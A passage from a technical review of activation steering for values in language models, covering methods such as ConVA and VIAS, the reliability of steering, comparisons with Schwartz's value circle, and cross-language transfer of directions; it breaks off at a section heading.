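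ConVA did particularly well against hostile prompts. When Jin and colleagues told Llama 2 to play someone who violates a value, then steered it toward that value, the success rate was no lower than without the instruction. Combining ConVA with a prompt in favour of the value gave slightly better results. ConVA has an advantage over prompting alone because a later prompt can contradict an earlier one. But the test used a fixed instruction, and a determined user would try many. Such a user might also find a wording that the gate doesn't recognise as being about values, in which case ConVA wouldn't steer at all.

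### Several values at once

Most real decisions involve more than one value. Adding up the directions for several values can steer a model toward all of them, but this fails if the directions are all nearly the same. Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *VIAS*, had this problem with 21 values that an organisation might want its AI systems to follow, such as confidentiality, innovation and accountability. Their dataset consists of workplace scenarios, each with a list of the values that matter in it. They first computed directions by contrasting answers that upheld all the listed values with answers that violated all of them. These directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.94, where 1 means that two directions are identical, and mostly captured the difference between complying and not complying.

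Value-Isolating Activation Steering (VIAS) builds each pair by having the model answer a scenario twice, once with a prompt that lists all the relevant values and once with a prompt that leaves one out. Mittal and colleagues keep the pair only if a judge model finds that the first answer complies with the omitted value and the second doesn't. Both answers must also comply with at least half of the other values. Of about 2,965 candidate pairs per model, only 384 to 803 passed the filter, and these were spread across 21 values.

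The new directions overlapped much less, with their average absolute cosine similarity falling to about 0.1 in Qwen and Mistral models and 0.45 in Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Mittal and colleagues then averaged the differences from all the pairs into a single vector, applied it to 800 test scenarios and counted the answers that complied with every relevant value.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5-mini |
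|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.8% | 63.9% | 61.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 63.8% | 62.0% | 63.5% |
| VIAS | 62.4% | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| Prompt that lists the values | 67.4% | 72.1% | 60.5% |
| Prompt and VIAS | 69.6% | 75.2% | 72.6% |

Combining steering with a prompt did best on all three models, but its lead over the prompt alone was not statistically significant on Qwen (p = 0.108) and narrowly missed significance on Mistral (p = 0.054). The gain on Phi was much larger, but it appeared with steering at layer 16, not at layer 27, where a probe read the values best. On Qwen, adding the prompt raised the best steering strength from 4 to 24, so a strength tuned without a prompt may be far from the best one with a prompt.

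The gains probably do not come from controlling each value separately. When Mittal and colleagues built a vector from only the values relevant to each scenario, it did slightly worse than the single vector on all three models, although the two versions also weighted the directions differently. Steering toward one value also did not change that value more than it changed the others. The single vector may therefore work largely as a general push toward careful compliance.

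Subbiah and colleagues had similar trouble with 36 features of personal writing style, such as a formal tone or frequent similes. They tested five ways of combining two directions, including adding them at different layers and averaging them after scaling each to length one. Every method weakened the traits in the text, by 16 to 40 points on a 100-point scale. On a Qwen model, the two methods that averaged scaled directions kept the text coherent, while the other three lowered its coherence below 50 out of 100. When they combined four directions, the text no longer showed the traits at all under most methods.

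### How much the effect varies

The effect of steering varies widely between prompts, which average success rates don't show. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to study these differences systematically, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about models' behaviour and attitudes, and steered a Llama 2 and a Qwen 1.5 chat model with mean differences. For each question, they measured the model's score for the answer that matched the target behaviour minus its score for the other answer. They did this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the results. A steep upward slope means steering works well on that question, and a downward slope means it moves the model away from the target behaviour.

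The slopes varied widely for every behaviour. In several of the datasets, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half of the questions. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the test on 36 of these datasets with Llama 2. Steering moved the model away from the intended answer on about a third of all questions, and the share ranged from 3% for the best behaviour to 50% for the worst. These figures count any movement in the wrong direction, however small, so steering changed the model's actual choice for the worse less often.

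Part of the variation came from the answer labels rather than the behaviour. Tan and colleagues had balanced the pairs so that "A" and "B" marked the target answer equally often, but the model was still easier to steer toward one letter than the other. The easier letter differed between datasets. "Yes" and "No" had similar effects.

More data wouldn't make the direction work for every question either. Braun and colleagues found that two random samples of 200 to 500 examples already gave almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. They also tried seven prompt formats for extracting the direction. These gave quite different directions, with similarities as low as 0.07, but none steered clearly better than the others. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one format tended to be hard with all of them.

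In Braun and colleagues' data, steering had larger effects and fewer reversals for behaviours whose individual pairs differed in similar directions. Suppose two pairs differ by (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2). The mean difference is (1, 0), and each pair's difference has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with it. If the pairs differ by (1, 3) and (1, −3), the mean difference is still (1, 0), but the similarity is only 0.32, and no single vector suits both pairs. Effects were also larger and reversals fewer for behaviours whose positive and negative activations overlapped less along the mean difference. Both measures can be computed before any steering, so a researcher can tell early that a value is likely to be a poor candidate. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* suggests that the method is too simple, since adding one constant vector can't capture a behaviour that the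 model represents in a more complicated way.

These studies used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old. Subbiah and colleagues found comparable variation in free-form writing by Qwen2.5-7B and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Formal tone, bullet points and rhetorical questions were among the easiest traits to produce in both models, while rhyme, screenplay format and third-person narration were among the hardest. The easy traits are mostly ones that chat models show without steering and that affect a whole text, whereas rhyme mainly affects the ends of lines. Steering worked for some traits in only one model, such as emojis in Qwen.

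Success also depends on the task. Subbiah and colleagues extracted and tuned their directions on short questions, such as how to improve one's public speaking, then used them for summaries and emails. Many traits became much weaker, especially in summaries, although a few became stronger. Some of the change may come from the scoring, because they used a different judge and scale for the summaries and emails. Tan and colleagues saw a milder drop when they added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Directions usually still worked, but on average less well, and they carried over best between prompts that already made the model behave similarly. This is a practical limitation, because people mostly want to steer a model toward things it wouldn't otherwise do.

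*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) found that the same steering direction could look more effective in agents than in chat at one strength and less effective at another. Comparisons between settings should therefore cover a range of strengths.

### When a prompt or fine-tuning does better

Prompting is usually the better choice when the target is specific. SteerEval, the benchmark of Xu and colleagues, defines each target at three levels of detail. For autonomy, the broadest level is to express autonomy in general. The next is to express it through self-directed choices, and the narrowest is to include the phrase "self-authored". A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 4 for the target, for following the instruction and for fluency, and Xu and colleagues combined the three scores so that a low score on any of them lowered the total considerably. These are the results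 for personality traits in Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters:

| Method | Broad target | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | 2.99 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
| Mean difference | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.05 |
| Vector trained on preferred answers | 3.04 | 3.48 | 2.12 |

Steering matched the prompt on broad targets but failed badly on exact wording. This helps explain why Wu and colleagues, whose concepts were often narrow, found that prompting worked much better than steering. Values such as benevolence are broad, so they are among the better targets for steering. But the prompts here were again fairly simple, and adding three worked examples raised the prompt's score on broad targets to 3.10, level with the mean difference.

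A prompt also works on any model, while steering requires access to the activations, which providers of closed models generally don't give users. Where both are possible, the results from VIAS and ConVA favour using them together. Steering is most useful on its own when somebody else controls part of the prompt and may argue against the value.

There is less evidence on fine-tuning, and it is less consistent. In Mittal and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning corrected 36% of the individual value judgements that Qwen had originally failed, while steering without a prompt corrected at most 24%. But fine-tuning's overall gain on Qwen was too small to be statistically reliable, and the fine-tuned Mistral scored below the original model. As with ConVA, the experiment tested one low-compute form of fine-tuning on small models. A developer with good examples of the desired behaviour and the budget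 to retrain could well do better.

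## Checking that the direction carries the value and not a shortcut

A steered model can score higher on questions about a value for reasons that have little to do with it. Tan and colleagues found that their directions favoured particular answer letters. A direction might also make a model agree with whatever the question suggests, repeat the value's vocabulary or follow instructions more readily. Such shortcuts may not matter to someone who only wants higher scores on similar questions, but they matter a great deal for moving the value, because a shortcut could work in another language or model even if the value is absent there.

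### Comparing directions with Schwartz's circle

Abootorabi and colleagues tested whether the directions for different values relate to each other as the values do in Schwartz's theory. If the directions capture what the values mean, those for compatible values should be similar and those for conflicting values should be opposed. A vector that merely produces the right answers need not follow this pattern.

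They placed their twenty values at equal steps of 18 degrees around the circle. For two values k steps apart, counting the shorter way round, the predicted cosine similarity of their directions is

T = cos(18° × k)

Neighbouring values should therefore have a similarity of 0.95. Independence of thought and dominance over people are five steps apart, or 90 degrees, so their predicted similarity is 0. Independence of thought and tradition are ten steps apart, on opposite sides of the circle, so their predicted similarity is −1.

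Most of the texts came from a collection of arguments that crowdworkers had labelled with the values each argument expresses. Abootorabi and colleagues turned each argument's conclusion into a question, used its premise as the positive answer, and had a language model write the neutral answer. They used 200 pairs per value. Some of the steering methods rotate activations or move them in several small steps, so they have no single vector to compare. The researchers therefore defined every method's direction as the average change it made to the activations.

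Before comparing the twenty directions, they subtracted the average of all twenty from each. Every direction points partly from "no value" to "some value", and this shared part can make directions for different values look similar. Suppose the direction for benevolence is (3, 1), the one for power is (3, −1), and the average is (3, 0). The first two have a cosine similarity of 0.8 because they share a large first component, even though their second components are opposite. After subtraction they become (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a similarity of −1. The subtraction also removes other things the directions share, such as differences in style between human and machine writing.

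Twenty values form 190 pairs. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and measured similarities of these pairs, which is 1 when both rank the pairs in the same order. The first four methods use differences between activations, and the last three optimise a vector on the model's outputs.

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B before chat training | Qwen3.5-9B after chat training | Llama 3.1 8B before chat training |
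|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference in autoencoder features | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Mean difference | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Rotation toward the mean difference | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Small steps guided by a classifier | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| *Activations without steering* | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Vector trained on preferred answers | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Vector trained on answer probabilities | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.05 |
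| Approximation of one training step | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.04 |

The activation-based methods matched the circle better than the unsteered activations did in every column, and the output-optimised methods never did. Even the best correlation, 0.51, means that the circle accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the measured similarities. For the mean difference on the original Qwen model, pairs from the same family of values were on average 0.39 more similar than pairs from opposing groups, whereas on a perfect circle that gap would be more than 1. Some deviation from the circle is expected, since human questionnaire answers also form only an approximate circle.

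Larger models matched the circle better. With the mean difference, the correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.46 as Qwen3.5 grew from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, and from 0.13 to 0.41 as Gemma 3 grew from 1 to 12 billion. However, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters reached only 0.38 despite being much stronger, so general ability doesn't guarantee a match.

### How much the match proves

Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the extraction with 200 new examples per value, and again with every question and answer paraphrased. On Qwen, the mean difference scored 0.44 and 0.46, almost the same as before, while none of the output-optimised methods exceeded 0.09. So the particular examples and their wording don't explain the result.

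Overlapping labels are a more serious concern. The researchers made about 25,500 pairs from 9,324 arguments, so the average argument appears under nearly three values. If many arguments express both benevolence and universalism, the directions for these two values will be similar simply because they come partly from the same texts. To test this, Abootorabi and colleagues favoured arguments with a single label, which made up about half of the new set. The correlation for the mean difference fell to 0.32 on Qwen and 0.43 on Llama, still well above the output-optimised methods, which reached at most 0.07. They note that the correlation for unsteered activations also fell, and attribute the drop partly to the different mix of examples. But unsteered activations averaged over shared texts would also resemble one another, so overlap explains the drop equally well. Shared labels probably account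 for some of the original match, and a test with only single-label arguments might lower it further.

The reported significance levels, such as p < 10⁻¹³ for the best method, are also overstated because they are calculated as if the 190 similarities were independent, although each direction is involved in 19 of them. Puzzlingly, the mean difference on Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.50 in the comparison of methods but 0.37 in the comparison of model families. The contrast between kinds of method is more trustworthy than any single correlation because all the methods used the same texts and labels.

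Plots that show value directions arranged in a circle are even weaker evidence. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, projected directions for Schwartz's ten values into two dimensions, then rotated and scaled them to fit his circle as closely as possible. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model, the fit was 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while random directions scored 0.23 after the same fitting. On Llama 3.1 8B, both scored 0.25. Fitting only the four wider groups of values gave 0.71 on Qwen, but random directions reached 0.56, because four points are easy to fit.

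Abootorabi and colleagues also tried a second theory, which divides morality into six foundations. Care and equality form one family, while proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity form the other. With activation-based methods, directions within a family were 0.04 to 0.10 more similar than directions from different families. For output-optimised methods the difference ranged from −0.03 to 0.03, and for unsteered activations it was close to zero. This agrees with the first test but adds only a little to it, because the theory doesn't specify distances between individual foundations and the comparison uses only 15 pairs.

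### What steering toward one value does to the others

The circle also implies that steering toward one value should strengthen its neighbours and weaken its opposites. To test this, Abootorabi and colleagues steered toward each of the twenty values in turn and measured the change in how often the model chose the answer aligned with each of the other nineteen, which gave 380 changes per method. Some directions raise scores on everything, and some values are easy to raise with any direction, so the researchers subtracted the average effect of each direction and the average gain for each value, leaving only the effect specific to each pair.

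They then averaged the effects at each distance around the circle and checked whether they declined from neighbouring to opposing values. On Qwen, the rank correlation between effect and closeness was 0.33 to 0.83 for the activation-based methods and 0.08 to 0.20 for the output-optimised ones. On Llama, it was 0.43 to 0.99 for the activation-based methods but negative for the output-optimised ones, meaning that steering with the latter tended to help opposing values more than neighbouring ones.

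This is better evidence than the similarities alone, because it concerns what the model does. But overlapping labels could contribute here too, if an argument used to extract one value's direction has a near copy among the test questions for its neighbour. The methods also differed in strength, though the two groups were fairly close on Qwen. On Llama, the output-optimised methods raised the share of answers aligned with the target value by 6 to 7.5 percentage points, while three of the four activation-based methods raised it by more than 17. The fourth, which takes small steps guided by a classifier, raised it by 6.6 points and still matched the circle at 0.31, so weak steering alone doesn't remove the pattern.

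Across all seven methods and both models, a method's match with the circle correlated at 0.84 with one measure of how well its side effects followed the theory. Its success on the target value correlated with the same measure at 0.78. With only 14 data points, this difference is too small to show that the match with the circle is the better predictor.

Other experiments found side effects that also make psychological sense. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) steered 14 models toward moral foundations, then gave them a questionnaire on Schwartz's values and a question about political ideology. The answers shifted broadly as research on people would suggest, including the known link between conservatism and the group of foundations that contains loyalty and authority. In *VALUEFLOW* (2026), models steered toward two opposed values at once usually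 favoured one, and they tended to favour conformity over hedonism.

### A shortcut or a different structure

A direction could fail to match Schwartz's circle because it is a shortcut, or because the model's values are structured differently from people's. The circle describes human values, which conflict partly because people have limited time and money, and a language model doesn't have those limits.

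Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, looked for such a structure without assuming a circle. They gave a questionnaire on 17 values to two chat models, Gemma with 2 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion. The models answered in 101 roles, such as an energy manager with a certain personality type, and in each role under 25 changes to autoencoder features. The researchers used a standard algorithm to infer a causal graph from the resulting 2,525 value profiles. An arrow from one value to another in this graph means that changing the first tends to change the second. For comparison, they had GPT-4o draw a graph of the same values based on Schwartz's theory and common sense.

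Kang and colleagues tested both graphs on new roles and new questions. Whenever steering changed one value, they checked whether the values downstream of it in the graph had changed too. If a graph is useful, those downstream values should change more often than the rest.

| Model and steering method | Inferred graph: downstream values that changed | Inferred graph: other values that changed | GPT-4o's graph: downstream values that changed | GPT-4o's graph: other values that changed |
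|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, roles | 69% | 56% | 51% | 60% |
| Gemma, autoencoder features | 57% | 51% | 43% | 53% |
| Llama 3, roles | 57% | 47% | 45% | 50% |
| Llama 3, autoencoder features | 74% | 46% | 49% | 55% |

In all four cases, the graph inferred from each model's own answers helped predict which values would change. GPT-4o's graph was misleading, because the values it marked as downstream changed less often than the others. The graphs Gemma and Llama drew of their own values did no better than GPT-4o's. The models' values therefore affected one another in a repeatable way that neither common sense nor the models' own descriptions captured.

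This is only an indirect test of Schwartz's theory. The 17 values include breadth of interest, social cynicism and anxiety disorder, which have no clear place on his circle, so GPT-4o's placement of them was a guess. The test also counts any change in a value, up or down, so it can't show whether opposing values move in opposite directions. And about half of the values that were predicted to stay the same changed anyway.

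Still, a poor match with the human circle is not enough to establish a shortcut. The case against the output-optimised vectors is stronger because other methods found traces of the circle in the same model. The optimised vectors probably miss it because they were optimised only to change the answer. Someone who doubts the circle could instead check whether a vector's side effects resemble those of other ways to strengthen the same value in that model.

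The correlations fell after chat training for all the methods, which makes the drop harder to interpret. Chat training may have weakened the structure or changed it into one that the circle doesn't describe. The drop may also depend on the developer. Abootorabi and colleagues compared versions before and after chat training only for a Qwen model, and Yu and colleagues found that Qwen was unusual in how chat training changed the effect of steering toward moral foundations. In all four Qwen models they tested, the effect was two to four times as large before chat training as after it, whereas chat training more than tripled it in Llama 3.1 8B and increased it about twentyfold in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. These figures measure how strongly the directions act, not how they are arranged, but they are a reason not to generalise from Qwen.

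### Values a model holds and values it can act out

A direction with the right meaning may still reflect the model's ability to play a role. Many researchers write contrast pairs by telling the model to express a value and then telling it not to, so the resulting direction could represent either the value or the act of following an instruction about it.

Han and colleagues collected 26,334 questions that real users had asked chatbots, then had each model answer them twice, once without any instruction about values and once with a prompt such as "You value Stimulation". GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. The mean difference between answers that did and didn't express it gave an *intrinsic* direction when computed on the uninstructed answers and a *prompted* direction when computed on the instructed ones.

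For each value, the two directions overlapped but were far from identical. To find out what each contributed, Han and colleagues removed the overlap. For the intrinsic direction v, with p as the prompted one, what remains is

v − [(v·p)/(p·p)] p

which is perpendicular to p. They removed the overlap from the prompted direction in the same way. This is how much each direction raised the expression of values in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, averaged over ten values:

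| Direction | Questionnaire, 6-point scale | Written answers, 10-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.86 | +1.03 |
| Prompted | +2.44 | +1.12 |
| Intrinsic without the overlap | +0.23 | +0.57 |
| Prompted without the overlap | +1.31 | +0.52 |

On the questionnaire, the part unique to the prompted direction kept more than half of its effect, but in written answers it did no better than the part unique to the intrinsic direction. A questionnaire could therefore make a prompted direction look much better than it is.

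Much of what prompting adds is not specific to the value being prompted. Han and colleagues subtracted the intrinsic direction from the prompted one for each of the ten values and found that the differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.48. They suspect that this common part makes the model more compliant with instructions. Adding it weakened the models' refusals of harmful requests. It also improved how well models followed instructions about grammatical gender in translations, raising Qwen's accuracy from 40% to 45% and Llama's from 46% to 52%. But it halved Llama's success with requirements such as output format and keywords, so "compliance" is only a rough description of its effect.

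Answers steered toward achievement often included "work" and "project" with the intrinsic direction, and "achievement", "growth" and "goals" with the prompted direction. In general, answers steered with intrinsic directions were more varied, and so were the models' uninstructed answers.

An intrinsic direction may partly reflect the topics of the questions, so it isn't enough to show that the model holds a value. The uninstructed answers that express achievement mostly respond to different questions from those that don't, since questions about careers draw more talk of achievement than questions about soup. Averaging over thousands of questions doesn't remove this difference in topic. It may be one reason why the neurons unique to the intrinsic direction for achievement responded to mentions of personal projects and effort, even in text that didn't mention the value itself. The prompted direction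 has less of this problem, because a prompt can get the model to express the value on any topic. Extracting both directions and keeping the part they share avoids some of the weaknesses of each.

### Talk and choices

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) checked whether steering changes what a model chooses as well as how it talks. They extracted a direction for altruism from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, using instructions to be selfless or self-interested, and had the steered model play economic games. They measured its choices by how much money it gave away, and GPT-4.1-mini rated how altruistic each answer sounded.

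In the simplest game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with it. Steering therefore changed the model's decisions, but it often had a larger effect on what the model said. In a game where the model had cost the other player $100 and could make amends, the strongest steering tripled the altruism ratings but increased the payment by only 50%.

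Steering the model towards forgiveness moved its words and its choices in opposite directions in several games. In one, the model could invest money with a partner who had kept everything last time. With stronger steering, GPT-4.1-mini rated the model's answers as more forgiving, but the model invested less. It wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent around $30 as a cautious first step. Without steering, it was more likely to sympathise with the partner's difficulties and consider what it could gain by investing. A researcher who saw only the ratings would have concluded that the direction worked.

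Steering away from altruism was also unreliable. Mild negative steering made the model slightly more selfish, but stronger negative steering made it offer more money in two games. Selfishness may not be the exact opposite of altruism in the model's activations. If so, reversing the altruism direction doesn't give the selfishness direction.

Sun and Zhang also extracted a separate direction for expecting altruism from others. It changed the model's predictions about the other player more than the original direction did. Contrast pairs about generous people could mix the two directions, and steering with the mixture might make a model more trusting without making it much more generous.

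These experiments used one small model, imaginary money and single decisions with anonymous players. Han and colleagues found more encouraging results in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures that records harmful and power-seeking choices. Steering Qwen toward power increased both power-seeking and ethical violations, and steering it toward benevolence reduced both. Most value-steering results, including ConVA's, come from judge models that read what the steered model writes, so there is little evidence of how often a steered model's choices differ from what it writes.

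### Tasks the model already does well

If a direction only favours certain answers, steering with it should make the model do worse where those answers are wrong. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) uses this idea as a test. The paper studies logic, but the method applies equally to values.

When asked whether the first of two statements implied or contradicted the second, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 nearly always answered "entailment", meaning that the second follows from the first. This was correct for pairs such as "Alice is a friend of Bob" and "Bob is a friend of Alice". But the model missed all 4,957 contradictions, such as "Alice is married to Bob" followed by "Alice is married to Alice".

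Yuan and Vlachos extracted a direction from the difference between the model's successes and failures. When they steered only on the kinds of questions the model got wrong, its accuracy on them rose from 0% to 100%, and its other answers stayed the same because they weren't steered. But the direction seems to have made the model more likely to answer "contradiction" rather than better at recognising contradictions. When they applied it to 500 questions of the kind the model already answered well, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model called 298 true implications contradictions.

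The direction had only made the word "contradiction" more likely. The model succeeded only when the answer was "entailment", so the difference between successes and failures was also the difference between the two answer words. On three other reasoning tests, adding a constant to the score of the desired word gave exactly the same accuracy as steering. Steering had its full effect when applied only at the final answer and no effect when applied only during the reasoning before it.

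Yuan and Vlachos recommend four steps:

1. Find related tasks that use the same possible answers and that the model gets right at least 95% of the time.
2. Steer on all of these tasks, without selecting the ones where steering should help.
3. Count how many correct answers become wrong, and which answers replace them.
4. If accuracy holds, the direction may have improved the underlying ability. If it collapses and most of the errors are the answer that steering was meant to produce, the direction is a shortcut.

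Using the same answers matters because general knowledge questions whose answers are names or dates wouldn't expose a bias toward "contradiction". Steering strength matters too, but the evidence on it is inconsistent. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength fixed the contradictions without ruining the other answers, yet they report 100% accuracy on the mixed set with weaker steering. The collapse in accuracy is clear only at the strength they chose.

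One could test a direction for a value such as security on everyday choices where the riskier option is plainly better and the model already picks it, with the answer letters in random order. A direction that makes the model refuse to cross an empty street has captured something cruder than a reasonable concern for safety, and one that makes it favour a particular letter is a shortcut. Such a test might also explain why Llama 2 did so badly on exam questions when ConVA steered it without the gate. The published accuracy figures don't show whether it favoured one letter or was confused in general.

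A direction still needs these checks even if it works in another model. Yuan and Vlachos fitted a map from Llama's activations to those of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and used it to transfer their direction. Qwen's accuracy on the target questions rose from 6.2% to 96.6%, even though the direction contained little more than a preference for one answer word.

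## Moving a value between languages inside one model

A researcher can find a direction in a model using text in one language, then apply it unchanged when the same model processes text in another. Whether this works depends on how the model combines a text's language with its content.

In the simplest case, the two just add up. The activation for a text in language ℓ would then be

h = b + u_ℓ + αv

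As before, b is a fixed offset and αv is the value's contribution. The new term, u_ℓ, depends only on the language. Both halves of a contrast pair are in the same language, so u_ℓ cancels when we subtract one from the other, and every language gives the same v.

Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, found some support for the idea that a model's activations have a separate language part. They computed the mean difference in activations between English texts and matching texts in 19 other languages, and related languages had similar differences. They then tested Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems in 12 languages, using prompts with worked examples in English. Adding the difference for the problem's language to the activations raised average accuracy from 61.0% to 65.9%. Adding random vectors of the same length raised it to 62.4%, so not all of the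 gain came from the language.

A value's direction may still differ between languages, and the cosine similarity between two languages' directions doesn't determine how well one steers text in the other language. Suppose the direction is (2, 1, 0) in English and (2, 0, 1) in Swahili, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.8. If later layers respond only to the first entry, which the two directions share, the English direction steers Swahili text exactly as well as the Swahili one does. If they also respond to the third entry, the English direction steers Swahili text less well.

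### Seven value concepts in sixteen languages

In 2024, Xu and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of value directions across languages. For each of their seven value concepts, they took English text pairs from existing datasets and translated them into 15 languages with Google Translate. The number of pairs ranged from about 500 for harmfulness to nearly 23,000 for utilitarianism. They used 80% of the pairs to compute a mean difference for each language and layer, and kept the rest for testing.

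They chose three model families trained on different mixes of languages. English made up about 90% of Llama 2's initial training data but only 30% of BLOOMZ's, which also included large amounts of Chinese, French and Spanish. The Qwen models were trained mainly on English and Chinese.

The first measure was *recognition accuracy*. A direction recognises a test pair correctly if the positive text lies further along it than the negative text does, that is, if v·h⁺ > v·h⁻. Guessing would give 50%. These are the results for four concepts in the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and BLOOMZ, using each language's own direction:

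| Concept | Llama 2, English | Llama 2, Hungarian | Llama 2, Swahili | BLOOMZ, English | BLOOMZ, Hungarian | BLOOMZ, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 97.5% | 81.4% | 69.1% | 91.5% | 62.3% | 81.4% |
| Truthfulness | 84.5% | 81.2% | 69.7% | 84.1% | 68.5% | 78.5% |
| Fairness | 78.3% | 66.6% | 57.8% | 75.9% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Utilitarianism | 77.3% | 69.6% | 55.3% | 76.9% | 54.1% | 66.4% |

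Llama 2 was trained on a little Hungarian (0.03% of its data) but no Swahili, while BLOOMZ was trained on a little Swahili (about 0.015%) but no Hungarian. Each model did much better in the language it had been trained on, so even a tiny share of the training data seems to matter. Xu and colleagues report the best layer for each result, which slightly inflates the figures.

Some of the pairs also test something simpler than the concept they stand for. One utilitarianism pair contrasts getting free milkshakes with buying a giant one, which tests whether the model can tell which outcome is more pleasant. For harmfulness, Llama 2's accuracy averaged 98.7% across 16 languages, including four absent from its training data. But these pairs contrast unrelated requests, such as a question about customer segments and a request for malicious software, so a model could separate them by topic.

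The second measure was the cosine similarity between two languages' directions for the same concept. It was highest in the middle layers, probably because layers near the input and output deal more with the words of a particular language. In Llama 2, English directions were the least similar to those of other languages. In BLOOMZ, the least similar were those of Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa, which together made up less than 1% of the training data. Tamil and Telugu directions were still very similar to each other, as were Swahili and Chichewa directions, and each of these pairs belongs to one language family.

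These similarities should be judged against a baseline, the similarity between directions for different concepts. In Llama 2, English and French directions for the same concept had an average similarity of 0.95, so English was distinct only in relative terms. But English directions for different concepts had an average similarity of 0.56, perhaps because nearly every pair contrasts something good with something bad. A similarity of 0.5 between two languages' fairness directions would therefore not be evidence that they share anything specific to fairness. Abootorabi and colleagues removed this kind of overlap by subtracting the average direction, but Xu and colleagues did not.

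For the third measure, Xu and colleagues tested whether one language's direction recognises a concept in another language at least as well as the native direction does. This can happen when the native direction is noisy. The table shows, for each target language, how many of seven other languages passed this test, based on accuracy averaged over the concepts.

| Target language | Llama 2, 7 billion | BLOOMZ, 7 billion |
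|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 7 |
| Chinese | 1 | 1 |
| French | 2 | 7 |
| Spanish | 2 | 5 |
| Portuguese | 1 | 4 |
| Vietnamese | 1 | 7 |
| Catalan | 4 | 3 |
| Indonesian | 6 | 6 |

In Llama 2, no other language's direction could replace the English one, while six could replace the Indonesian one. Transfer ran mostly from languages with plenty of training data to those with little. In BLOOMZ, transfer was much more mutual, except for languages with extremely little data.

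Some of this asymmetry is built into the test, because a poor native direction is easier to match. When the source language had the higher native accuracy, its direction still often failed, passing about 55% of the time in Llama 2 and 68% in BLOOMZ. When the source had the lower accuracy, its direction passed 6% and 33% of the time. Xu and colleagues attribute BLOOMZ's higher pass rates to its more balanced training data, which is plausible, but the model families differ in other ways too. Pass rates also increased with model size, with BLOOMZ's overall rate rising from 48% at 560 million parameters to 71% at 7 billion.

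### The assistant persona in 31 languages

In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) found larger differences between languages in a much more capable model, Qwen3-32B, which supports more than 100 languages. They had it answer 50 questions as itself and in 30 roles, such as a shaman or a journalist, and computed the mean difference between the ordinary and the role-played answers. This gave a direction that runs from playing a character to being the usual helpful assistant. Many of a chat model's apparent values belong to that assistant character, though the direction is not itself a value.

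Across 30 languages, similarity to the English direction averaged 0.743, ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. It tended to be higher for languages with more available text, which Yoo and colleagues estimated from a large public collection of web pages. The average was 0.846 for languages with more than 1% of the pages, 0.777 for those with 0.1% to 1%, and 0.577 for the rest. Gemma 2 27B showed the same trend, as did Llama 3.3 70B, though less strongly.

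Noise explains little of the gap between Swahili and English. Two separate extractions in English had a similarity of 0.969, and two in Swahili had a similarity of 0.886. Correcting for this noise raises the similarity between Swahili and English only from 0.378 to about 0.41 (0.378 / √(0.969 × 0.886)).

Another possible explanation is that the model plays roles less well in Swahili. A judge model rated 82% of the answers as fully in character in the best-resourced languages, but only 38% in the least-resourced ones. Yoo and colleagues used only the fully in-character answers, which could favour easy roles in some languages. The trend remained, though, when they used all the answers.

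Although Chinese has plenty of text, its direction had a similarity of only 0.62 to the English one, the lowest of any well-resourced language. The Chinese direction was also the longest of all 31, so the model separates its ordinary answers from role-play more widely in Chinese than in the other languages. Yoo and colleagues suggest that Qwen's Chinese developer may have trained the model to follow particular rules in Chinese, such as those on politically sensitive topics. They couldn't test this because the training data are not public.

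The activations also lay in different places in different languages. Yoo and colleagues checked a published safety method that pushes an activation toward the assistant end whenever it falls below a threshold. With thresholds set on English text, the activations for the model's ordinary answers needed no push in English but fell below the average threshold in all 30 other languages. A researcher who carries a direction into another language may therefore have to readjust everything used with it. For example, ConVA calculates its push from a classifier's probability, and a classifier fitted to English activations could be badly calibrated for Swahili ones.

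### Steering other languages with an English direction

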